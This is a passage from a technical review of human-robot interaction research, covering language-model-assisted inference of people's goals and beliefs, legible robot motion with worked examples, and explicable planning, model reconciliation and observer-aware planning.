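Explicit planners need somebody to write down the possible goals, the actions and their effects. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts these planners with language and vision-language models, which are good at interpreting situations but don't explicitly reason about uncertainty and are unreliable planners. Most recent systems therefore combine the two and differ mainly in which parts they give to the language model.

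Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use a language model to generate possible mental states and estimate how likely the observed actions would be under each. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each mental state is, given those actions. This worked better than asking the model for the answer directly or having it reason step by step, even with small models that usually do badly on such tasks.

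*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a building game. A person and a robot arm have to build one structure together, but each has seen only a flat picture of it from their own side. For each picture the person might have seen, a language model predicts what the person would do and rates how well the prediction matches what the person has done. This avoids solving a separate planning problem for each picture. A conventional program checks that every move is physically possible before the arm makes it.

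In a pilot study, teams needed fewer steps with this system than with a version that did not infer what the person believed. The study had only five participants, so it shows little more than that the system works. The language model's ratings also may not behave like the probabilities Bayes' rule requires, so the robot could be much too sure of its guess.

*HINT-Plan*, a 2026 system, gives the language model a larger role. A vision-language model infers the person's goal, and a conventional planner works out what the person and the robot should each do. The system succeeded in 69.7 per cent of all trials, and in 99.6 per cent of those where it had identified both partners' goals correctly. Almost all the difficulty therefore lay in inferring goals rather than in planning, at least with simulated people who cooperated as the planner assumed.

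*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) provides the clearest test of what an explicit planner adds. A robot arm has to learn a task, such as sorting blocks into bowls, from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model looks at the demonstrations and writes several short programs, each describing what the person may have been trying to do. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that program were right.

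As in the mazes, the score depends on what the person could have done instead. The planner also measures how surprising the movement would be under a simpler explanation. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, "put the mug on the coaster" alone explains the movement poorly, since most quick ways of moving the mug would tilt it. "Keep it upright" is therefore probably part of the task. The vision-language model receives the scores and revises its programs, and the process repeats.

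On four tasks with a real arm, the method identified the person's intention in 75 per cent of trials. It succeeded in every trial of three tasks and in none of the fourth, so a different choice of tasks could easily have changed this figure. Without the planner's scores, the vision-language model never identified the intention. The behaviour the method planned for new scenes was correct 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three, compared with 10 per cent after three without the planner's scores. These figures exclude physical failures such as dropped objects. In a larger set of simulated tasks, the advantage was smaller but still clear, at 59 against 22 per cent after three demonstrations of the spatial tasks.

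So far, an explicit planner seems well worth using when the robot can describe the task in a form the planner can process. The arm in this study could only pick up, move and place objects. For activities that nobody has formalised, a robot may have only a language model's judgement to rely on.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Different mental states can produce exactly the same behaviour, a problem researchers call *identifiability*, so more computing power can't solve every problem of inference. Zandonati and colleagues point out that one sequence of actions could serve many tasks, and that a robot able to consider many explanations needs some prior idea of which are plausible.

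The food-truck student's walk was ambiguous in this way, and watching more walks like it might not resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a person goes to a cupboard for a mug. If p is how likely they think it is that the mug is there and R is how much they want it, the expected reward is p × R. This is 8 for someone with p = 0.8 and R = 10, and also for someone with p = 0.4 and R = 20. If the walk takes the same effort for both, the softmax rule predicts the same behaviour from both, so the robot couldn't tell them apart even after watching a hundred such walks.

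The rationality parameter β adds another ambiguity. Doubling all the rewards and costs and halving β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Allowing for mistakes also makes more goals fit the same actions. The actor who opened the wrong door might want the red gem and have planned poorly, or want the yellow gem and have acted clumsily. The robot's answer depends on which kind of mistake it considers more common.

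A robot can change the situation to find out which of two explanations for a person's behaviour is right. Suppose it tells the person that the mug is in the dishwasher downstairs, and the person believes it. The person's confidence of finding the mug there, p, is then 1 under both explanations. If the effort of going downstairs is 15 on the same scale as R, only a person who wants the mug enough (R = 20) should go. The robot could also ask the person. Often it doesn't need to tell the explanations apart, because both call for the same help. Whether the person was confident of finding the mug or wanted it badly, they would like to know that the cupboard is empty.

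### People who act to teach

The methods so far mostly assume that people act to get something done, not to show the robot anything. But Ho and Griffiths note that people change their behaviour in response to the system they are dealing with, and someone who knows a robot is watching may act to help it understand. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker may choose words to teach the listener, and that the listener may take this into account. They leave both possibilities out of their model to avoid several layers of reasoning by the speaker and listener about each other's minds.

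This simplification can mislead a robot. Suppose a person puts three red blocks in a bowl and leaves the blue ones on the table. If they are tidying up, they may have started with the nearest blocks, so the colour may mean nothing. If they are teaching, the colour probably matters, because a teacher who wanted all the blocks in the bowl would have included a blue one. A robot that mistakes teaching for tidying may put the blue blocks in the bowl too, and one that mistakes tidying for teaching may leave them on the table.

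## Robot motion that shows its goal early

A robot can also act so that the person watching understands it. Most robot motion is functional, meaning that it reaches the goal without collisions but doesn't take observers into account. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two kinds that do. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

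A robot can move as expected without making its intentions clear, although earlier roboticists often assumed that the first guaranteed the second. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) explains the difference by comparing movement with handwriting. People write their diaries out of habit and with little effort, as anyone who knows them would expect, but they take more trouble over a note that somebody else has to read. A robot arm faces a similar choice when two cups stand close together. The most direct reach to one cup is predictable but not legible, because for much of its length it is also a sensible reach to the other, and an observer cannot tell early on which cup the robot will take.

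### What the observer expects

Dragan and Srinivasa represent the observer's expectations as a cost, C, which gives a number to every path the robot could take. The lower the number, the more the observer expects the path. C describes what the observer *thinks* the robot is trying to save, such as distance or effort, and the robot's own software may be saving something else. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C. Other paths are possible, but they become less probable as their cost rises:

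P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

This is much like the softmax rule from the maze model, applied to a whole path at once. It has no separate β because the scale of C has the same effect.

Suppose the cost is the length of the path. A robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for a cup at (3, 4), while another cup stands at (−3, 4). Each cup is 5 units away. If the hand first moves one unit sideways to (1, 0) and then heads straight for the right-hand cup, the path is 5.47 units long. An observer who knows the goal finds this path 0.62 times as probable as the straight one, since exp(−0.47) is 0.62.

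### From part of a path to a goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal sees only the path so far, from the start S to the hand's current position Q. The model computes how probable each goal is with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) = (1 ÷ Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q)) ÷ exp(−V(S))] × P(goal)

- C(path so far) is the cost the robot has already spent.
- V(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from the current position to the goal in question.
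- V(S) is the lowest cost of getting there from the start. Without this term, nearby goals would look more likely just because they are near.
- P(goal) is the prior, as in the maze model, and dividing by Z does the rescaling.

The part in square brackets measures how much of a detour the robot would have made if it were going for that goal. Strictly, the observer should consider every way the robot might finish its path. Adding all these up takes too long for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and Srinivasa count only the one with the lowest cost. This shortcut suits a quadratic cost, such as the sum of squared speeds along the path, which they used in most of their examples.

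The table applies the formula to the two cups, which the observer at first thinks equally likely.

| First unit of travel | Shortest total to the right-hand cup | Shortest total to the left-hand cup | Probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the right-hand cup | 5.00 | 5.82 | 0.69 |
| Sideways to (1, 0) | 5.47 | 6.66 | 0.77 |

The sideways move wastes 0.47 units if the robot is heading for the right-hand cup and 1.66 if it is heading for the left-hand one. The observer compares the totals for the two cups, and the sideways move widens the gap between them. A less efficient movement can therefore be better evidence of the goal.

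The observer would also be less sure of the goal in a smaller scene. If everything were half as big, the first fifth of the straight path would make the observer only 60 per cent sure of the right-hand cup, because starting towards the wrong cup would waste less movement. The robot therefore needs to exaggerate its motion more when the goals are close to its hand or to each other.

### A score for the whole movement

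A path is more legible if the observer gives the true goal a high probability early on. Dragan and Srinivasa measure this with a weighted average over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The integral signs mean the formula adds up the values at every moment. The weight f(t) is usually the time remaining, so early moments count most. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) uses a similar weight for a robot that passes people in a hallway.

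For the two cups, suppose each movement takes five seconds, so the hand has to move slightly faster on the longer path. The observer's probability is checked once a second.

| Time | Weight | Straight path | Path by way of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average | | 0.83 | 0.87 |

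After three seconds the detour no longer has an advantage. It is worth making only if a person can use the extra second or so of warning, for instance to reach for the other cup.

### Why the robot exaggerates

A score lets a robot compare two given paths, but it still has to find a good one. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa do this by *gradient ascent*, a method that improves a path in many small steps:

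1. The program starts from the most predictable path and represents it as a list of positions along the way.
2. For each position, it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small shift would raise the legibility score fastest.
3. It shifts the positions in those directions and passes part of each shift on to the neighbouring positions, so the path bends like an elastic band. The start and the goal stay where they are.
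4. It repeats the last two steps with the new path.

In symbols, each round computes:

new path = old path + (1 ÷ η) × M⁻¹ × gradient

A larger η makes the step smaller. The matrix M⁻¹ spreads each shift along the path.

The second step produces exaggeration, one of the principles listed by Disney's animators, without anyone having to program it into the robot. At the start of the example, moving the hand forward brings it equally nearer to both cups, so an observer can't tell from that movement which one the robot is reaching for. Moving it to the right brings it nearer to one cup and farther from the other. The score therefore rises fastest when the hand moves exactly sideways, and the program bends the path to the right.

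If three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, because a bend to either side would suggest one of its neighbours. A legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps them tell the goals apart. The method for computing legible paths can get stuck on a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path would score higher, so the result may depend on the path it starts from.

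### The first test with people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether predictable and legible motion conflict for observers. They showed 432 people, recruited online, videos of three characters reaching for one of two nearby objects. The characters were a dot on a screen, a human with the head cropped out, and HERB, a robot with two arms. Each character made one movement that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility. The researchers designed these movements by hand, so the experiment tested the scores and not the search for better paths.

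Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched both movements and rated how well each matched their drawing. On a seven-point scale, they rated the predictable movement 0.8 points higher on average. Other participants watched a single movement and stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible movement and 5.73 for the predictable one, while guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically reliable, but each accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's responses.

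The predicted difference in *predictability* was clear for the dot but did not appear for HERB. People found HERB's legible movement at least as close to what they expected as its supposedly predictable one. Dragan and Srinivasa say the prediction held for the human, but they report a p-value of 0.28, meaning chance alone would often produce such a difference. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), gives the same figure. It may be a misprint for 0.028, but as printed it doesn't support the claim.

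To find out what had gone wrong with HERB, the researchers asked five more people how they expected it to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers:

- It would reach from the right, because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object.
- It would reach from the right because it would be more careful than a human.
- It would move one joint at a time, so its hand would travel in two straight lines.
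- It would grasp the bottle from above.
- It would push against the other object for support.

This is a problem for the whole method because both scores depend on C. If the robot has the wrong C, it can't reliably predict which path people expect or what they will infer when it departs from that path. Few people can predict how a large robot with 24 movable joints will reach for a bottle. Human arms are easier to predict because people have a lifetime of experience with them, and a dot is easier because it has no joints.

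A little experience with the robot may help. In a further test, 16 people first watched HERB make one predictable reach in a different situation, and 70 per cent then chose the predictable movement as the better match. Dragan reports this as significantly above chance. But if each person made a single choice, 70 per cent is about 11 people, and 11 or more out of 16 would choose that movement by chance about one time in ten.

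### When exaggeration stops helping

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with their usual cost function and two goals, bending the path further always raises the legibility score. A program that only maximises the score would therefore keep exaggerating the robot's arm movement. Real observers would eventually wonder whether the robot was broken or doing something other than reaching for a cup, but the model doesn't include those possibilities.

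Adding that option to the example gives a natural limit. Suppose the observer also considers a third explanation, "something else", with a weight of 0.05 whatever the robot does. (This number is illustrative and doesn't come from the experiments.) On the same scale, a goal has a weight of 1 if the path so far is perfectly efficient for it, and less if the path is wasteful. The hand first moves sideways, and the table gives the observer's probabilities at the end of that move.

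| Sideways move to | Whole path | Right-hand cup, if only cups are possible | Right-hand cup, with the third explanation | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.47 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| (2, 0) | 6.12 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| (3, 0) | 7.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| (5, 0) | 9.47 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

If the observer considers only the two cups, a longer detour makes them surer of the robot's goal. If they also consider the third explanation, a moderate detour works best, and a long one is worse than none.

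Dragan and Srinivasa restricted the search and left the observer model unchanged. They require C(path) ≤ b, where b is the predictability bound, the highest cost the movement may have. (They write this bound as β and call the region within it a trust region.) While the path's cost is below b, the program works as before. Once the cost reaches b, the program removes the part of each step that would raise the cost further. In the example, a bound of 5.5 would allow the detour through (1, 0) but not the one through (2, 0).

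They tested the bound on a dot heading for one of two goals. Seven videos showed the predictable path and six legible paths, with bounds of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. These bounds are measured in squared speeds, not length. Each participant watched one video, slowed down to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Of 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable answers. All the paths with a bound of 20 or more did better than the predictable path, and the average score was highest at 40. The choice of path accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation, a much larger effect than in the first experiment.

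The researchers had also predicted that scores would fall once the bound became too large, but the scores levelled off. At a bound of 320, however, people tended to answer either almost at once or only when the dot was arriving, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. Letting people choose when to stop the video is a poor way to measure that confusion.

The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people watched the first half of a path and then named the goal. They were more often right, and more confident, with a bound of 40 than with the predictable path or a bound of 320. With the bound of 320, they also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. (The papers print p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320. This must be an error, since the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.02.)

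The follow-up supports the idea of a limit, but the figure of 40 applies only to this scene and this cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the right bound from the user, or setting it according to how ambiguous the situation is. They also suspect that human movement needs a tighter bound, since in the first experiment even slightly odd human movements seemed to make participants hesitate.

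### What the observer can see

The formula also assumes that the observer knows exactly where the robot's hand is, but someone sitting beside the robot may hardly notice a bend that is obvious from above.

This may be one reason why exaggeration doesn't always help. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, once while the experimenter ignored them and once while the experimenter watched, in either order. When watched, they had to make their target as clear as possible through movement alone. They took longer to reach (750 milliseconds against 650), opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and often changed how they grasped the bottle. Few bent their path noticeably, although the video would have missed deviations of a centimetre or two.

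Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated arm and had 30 people guess its target in 96 short videos. They measured how much of each video people needed to see to answer correctly, and counted a wrong answer as the whole video. On average, people needed 53 per cent of the video with no cues and 44 per cent with all four cues together. Exaggeration alone made the robot harder to understand, raising the average to 63 per cent.

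The researchers suspect that the flat picture and fixed viewpoint were partly to blame, because the arm always exaggerated sideways and depth was hard to judge. They based the arm's movements on those of one participant and did not search for the most legible path. The result is therefore evidence against exaggeration as a general rule, but weaker evidence against the formula, which might have chosen a different movement. It also suggests that timing and grip deserve more attention, since researchers usually apply the formula only to the path of the hand.

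Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, stopped assuming that the observer sees everything. Their program projects the path and the goals onto a flat picture of the scene from where the observer sits, as a camera would, then scores the path in that picture. From the side, a bottle that is farther away appears higher up, so the robot bends its path upwards instead of sideways to show that it is reaching for the farther bottle.

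They also modelled objects that block the observer's view. While the robot's hand is hidden, the observer can estimate its position from the time elapsed, but the hand's actual path doesn't affect that estimate. The robot should therefore move its hand more or less straight while it is hidden and exaggerate the motion only where the observer can see it.

In a test with 94 usable responses, a dot passed behind an obstruction with a small window in it. The program that accounted for the obstruction steered the dot past the window, while the older program made it swing wide and miss it. People understood the first path better, mainly while the dot was behind the obstruction. A second test, with 196 responses, found a smaller benefit from taking the viewpoint into account. Near the end of the movement in that test, the dot came down towards its goal, and several people thought it was changing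 its mind.

With a simulated robot arm, taking the viewpoint into account raised the share of correct guesses from 20 to 44 per cent. But if people had two goals to choose from, as in the tests with the dot, they would have got half right by chance. In that case, the original movement would have misled most people, and the improved one would have misled fewer. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that from some viewpoints the arm alone may not be enough to show the goal, and that the robot should also move its head and torso.

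A robot may also have several people around it, each with a different view. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the planning to several observers with limited visibility, and covers both paths that show the goal and paths that hide it.

### Learning what people expect, or teaching them

The interviews about HERB suggest that no single C will suit everyone. One remedy is to have people demonstrate how they think the robot should move, then have the robot work out which cost would make those demonstrations efficient. An engineer then doesn't need to know in advance what observers expect. This works for simple movements, but the calculation becomes too hard for an arm with many joints. For such arms, Dragan's thesis proposes adapting a person's demonstration to each new situation without first learning a general cost. Novices also find it hard to give good demonstrations.

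*SLOT-V* (2022) learns its model of the observer from labelled examples. Earlier methods all used a hand-written formula to predict what people would infer. A learned model could in principle use cues that nobody thought to include in a formula, but it needs data from observers like the ones the robot will meet.

The opposite approach leaves the robot's movement alone and changes what people expect. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed 25 people 13 videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after watching, participants saw three possible movements in each of six situations and picked the one they expected. They chose HERB's real movement 62 per cent of the time before the training and 77 per cent afterwards. They did not improve in situations at the edge of the range they had seen.

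A second group of 24 trained on a less natural movement, in which HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Their accuracy rose only from 34 to 48 per cent. When the more natural movement was one of the options, more people picked it than the one they had trained on. Training with 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 didn't help. So people can get used to a robot to some extent, but they can't make up for a badly chosen movement. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with the test, since no comparison group took both tests without the training.

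In a third experiment, 16 people stood beside the real robot, as close as they thought they could without its arm hitting them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and half were now too close. A movement that people find easy to predict can therefore make them overconfident about exactly where the arm will go.

### Choosing how legible to be

Even with the right observer model, a robot shouldn't always move as legibly as possible. If only one cup is on the table, a detour wastes time, and when time is short, a slightly ambiguous movement may be good enough. The predictability bound gives some control over how legible the motion is, but the robot has to run the search again for each new path.

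Several recent systems instead use diffusion models, which learn from many example paths to turn random noise into a similar path. The earlier Legibility Diffuser used one to imitate the most legible of the movements that people had demonstrated. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) added a setting for how legible the path should be, from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible.

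To train their system, they generated many different curved paths to each goal and ranked them by legibility. One diffusion model learned to produce a path with a given rank, and a second learned to turn the path into arm movements. Their observer model is simpler than the original one. In it, a goal is more likely the closer the hand is to it, regardless of how the hand got there, how fast it is moving or how much effort the movement takes. They call paths in the middle of the ranking "predictable", but the ranking doesn't measure whether people would expect those paths.

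They tested the system in simulation, with an arm reaching for one of two blocks. At the most legible setting, the arm reached its target block every time and did about as well as Legibility Diffuser on two legibility scores. The paths also became steadily more legible as the setting increased. But no people took part, and both scores are calculated from the distance between the robot's hand and the blocks. Given what happened with HERB, good scores like these are only weak evidence that people would understand the robot sooner.

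These methods are hard to compare when researchers test each one on movements designed to suit it. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) proposes applying different legibility measures to the same set of movements, produced independently of all the measures. It provides videos of a real arm picking up one of three objects and simulations of an arm picking up one of four.

The right setting also depends on the scene. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and for needing its settings adjusted by hand. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot helps a person reach their goal rather than having one of its own, so its movement has to show which goal it has inferred and how certain that inference is.

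## Plans that match people's expectations, and explanations that correct them

People misjudged how HERB would reach for a bottle because they had the wrong idea of what was easy for its arm. People can make similar misjudgements in longer tasks when they are wrong about what the robot can do or what is in its way. Suppose a robot carrying parcels from a mail room to an office has found a door on the direct route locked, so it sets off down a long corridor. This looks like a mistake to the person in the mail room, who thinks the door is open.

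### Two models of the same robot

The robot plans with its own model of its abilities and surroundings, but the person judges the plan by their own model of the robot. Here, the person doesn't know about the lock, or that the robot moves very slowly on the thick carpet in the open-plan office. The table gives illustrative travel times under each model.

| Route | Person's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
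| Through the door | 20 seconds | Impossible |
| Through the open-plan office | 25 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Long corridor | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |

The robot's best plan is to take the long corridor, but the person thinks this wastes 30 seconds. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes two remedies.

One option is to choose an *explicable plan*, which works in the robot's model and is close to the best plan in the person's model. Here that means going through the open-plan office. If the person sees only which way the robot sets off, the plan appears to waste just 5 seconds, but it actually takes 70 seconds, 20 more than the corridor route.

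The other remedy, *model reconciliation*, keeps the best plan and corrects the person's model. The robot has to say both that the door is locked and that the carpet slows it down. If it mentioned only the door, the person would expect it to go through the open-plan office. Once the person knows both facts, the corridor looks best to them too. If each fact takes 3 seconds to say, the explanation takes 6 seconds of the person's attention and doesn't lengthen the journey.

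Over ten trips, the explicable plan wastes 200 seconds, while a person who remembers the explanation needs it only once. But a robot that passes strangers in a busy building may have no chance to explain. An explicable plan also leaves the person's mistaken beliefs uncorrected, so the person may later count on the robot to deliver an urgent parcel in 20 seconds. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that such plans could count as white lies.

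### Finding the fewest facts

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate reconciliation with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who knows none of this would see the tuck as a wasted step. Telling them that Fetch has to tuck its arm before it moves is enough to correct that impression.

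A program can find the shortest sufficient explanation by searching through possible corrections:

1. It starts with the person's model and checks whether the robot's plan is the best one in it.
2. If not, it tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, and works out the best plan again after each change.
3. It stops at the first set that makes the robot's plan the best.

Every correction has to bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the program can't invent a convenient excuse.

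The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later learn that Fetch must lower its torso before driving, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, they will expect a separate crouch and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation that includes both facts avoids this problem, because no further true fact about the robot can then make the plan look wrong.

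Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, and created the person's model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanations had two or three facts, and the more durable ones had three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, even the shortest explanations had four or five facts, so they covered all or nearly all of the differences.

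The search can also be very slow. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Ten differences allow 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the program has to solve a new planning problem for each set it checks.

The method also assumes that the robot already knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Someone who hears about the lock and the carpet may still not work out that the corridor is now the best route. A later empirical companion paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), cautions that it is hard to turn a model of the person into a good explanation because people's abilities and preferences vary.

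Several explanations can be equally short, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory. So the number of facts in an explanation is an incomplete measure of how good it is. A robot could weight each fact separately when searching for an explanation, but somebody would first have to find out which facts people care about.

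*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead starts from the person's question. Someone might ask why the robot didn't go through the open-plan office. The planner adds that route as a requirement, finds the best plan that meets it, and can answer that this plan would take 70 seconds instead of 50. The robot doesn't have to guess which alternative the person had in mind, but people get an explanation only if they ask.

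### When the robot fits no known model

People often have several ideas about what a robot is doing and aren't sure which is right. Sreedharan and colleagues represent each idea as a model with a probability, and use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as the person watches. They add the hypothesis that the robot follows none of the models the person knows. Under this hypothesis, every possible behaviour is equally likely, as if the robot acted at random. It corresponds to "something else" in the two-cups example.

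Three measures then come from the same calculation:

- *Explicability* is the probability that the robot follows one of the known models.
- *Legibility* is the total probability of the known models that share the robot's true goal, or whatever other feature it is trying to show.
- *Predictability* is the probability of the rest of the robot's behaviour, given what the person has seen.

Their example is an office robot that may be fetching coffee or delivering mail. The table adds illustrative numbers. The robot is fetching coffee, but the person initially assigns a probability of 45 per cent to coffee, 45 per cent to mail and 10 per cent to neither. If the robot is doing neither, each possible start to its path has a 1 per cent chance.

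| Start of the path | Its chance if coffee | Its chance if mail | Belief in coffee | Belief in mail | Belief in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both goals | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% | Under 1% |
| Efficient for coffee only | 30% | 1% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Wasteful for both, with one way to continue | 0.2% | 0.2% | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Very wasteful for coffee, impossible for mail | 0.05% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 82% |

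Both efficient starts are explicable, but only the one that fits only the coffee goal is legible. The start that can continue in only one way is highly predictable, even though the person can't tell the robot's goal.

If coffee and mail were the only possible goals, the very wasteful start would make the person certain that the goal was coffee. Once "neither" is also possible, the same start fails for the same reason as a long detour to a cup. A very inexplicable plan therefore can't be very legible.

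Sreedharan and colleagues derive this from the definitions and don't test it on people. The random model also seems too crude to capture how people react when a robot surprises them. Someone who sees it stop in the middle of a corridor may well think of a flat battery, which explains the stop far better than random movement does. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that over repeated encounters the robot may need to identify the new hypotheses people form.

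### Planning with an observer in mind

To score well on these measures, a robot has to plan for the effect of its actions on what the observer believes. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, define an *observer-aware MDP* for this purpose. It adds three things to an ordinary MDP:

- a list of possible types of robot, such as robots with different goals or abilities
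- a rule for how the observer's beliefs about the type change, for which they mostly use the softmax and Bayes' rule from the maze model
- a reward that depends on those beliefs.

The planner produces legible behaviour when it is rewarded for the observer's belief in the robot's true goal, and explicable behaviour when it is penalised for the observer's belief that the robot is acting at random. When Miura and Zilberstein combined the reward and the penalty in a maze, the robot still made a detour to show its goal, but a smaller one.

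Their example of a self-driving car shows why this might be useful. A pedestrian at a crossing doesn't know whether the car has detected them. To save time, the car could approach quickly and brake late. The most legible plan is to brake immediately and keep braking until the car stops, because a car that hadn't detected the pedestrian would have no reason to do this.

Such problems are hard because the value of a state can depend on how the car got there. In an ordinary MDP, the planner can work out each state's value once. With an observer, two cars at the same place and speed can have different values because one braked earlier and the pedestrian is now surer of it. The planner may therefore have to consider whole histories. The maze allows nine moves per step, which gives about 3.5 billion sequences of ten moves.

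Methods for POMDPs don't solve this, because they track the robot's own beliefs rather than the observer's. Many also rely on a mathematical property of the value function that observer-aware problems may lack. Miura and Zilberstein proved that planning for a Bayesian observer over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

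Approximate answers are easier to get. In their experiments, exact search failed to finish some maze and driving problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. An approximate method called UCT, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, improved on the ordinary best plan in every problem except one, where the ordinary plan was already as explicable as possible. But after a fixed number of simulations, UCT can't guarantee how close its plan is to the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) provides methods with such guarantees.

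The framework assumes that the observer only watches. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't quite fit the crossing, where a pedestrian may step out as soon as the car slows. The framework also assumes that everyone can see the full state, an assumption that *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) relaxes. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein let the planner choose messages as well as actions, so a robot could say something when showing it through actions would take too long.

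### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Persiani and Hellström avoid the need for a special solver. Their method relies on existing software that produces many different plans for the same goal:

1. The planner generates up to 200 plans that reach the robot's true goal.
2. The program translates each plan into the observer's model of the robot, which may leave out obstacles or some of the robot's actions.
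3. After each step of a plan, it scores how well the actions so far fit each candidate goal. The score is the cost of the best plan for that goal, divided by the cost of the best plan for it that includes those actions.
4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks the plan that makes the true goal clearest on average, minus a penalty for length.

Suppose a robot could normally reach either of two goals in 10 steps. Counting the steps it has already taken, it will need 12 to reach the true goal and 20 to reach the other. The scores are 0.83 (10/12) and 0.50 (10/20), so the observer should favour the true goal.

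Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems in each of nine planning domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plans with the most efficient ones in five of these domains, for an observer who sees every action. Legibility and length are given as multiples of the most efficient plan's values, so a length of 2 means the chosen plan is twice as long.

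| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making a robot's plans legible takes little extra effort in some domains, a lot in others, and is sometimes impossible. Without a penalty, the robot could raise its score in the block-stacking problems by repeating loops of actions, which made its plans six times as long. The arm that never stops exaggerating its motion has the same fault. The same model chose and scored the plans, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

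### Reasons given in words

When a robot with an explicit planner explains that a door is locked, the explanation comes from the same model the robot used to rule out the door. This is not true of *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into actions. Many first generate a reason in words, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". The reason may sound right even if something else determined the action, and a person who relies on it may predict the robot's behaviour less well than before hearing it.

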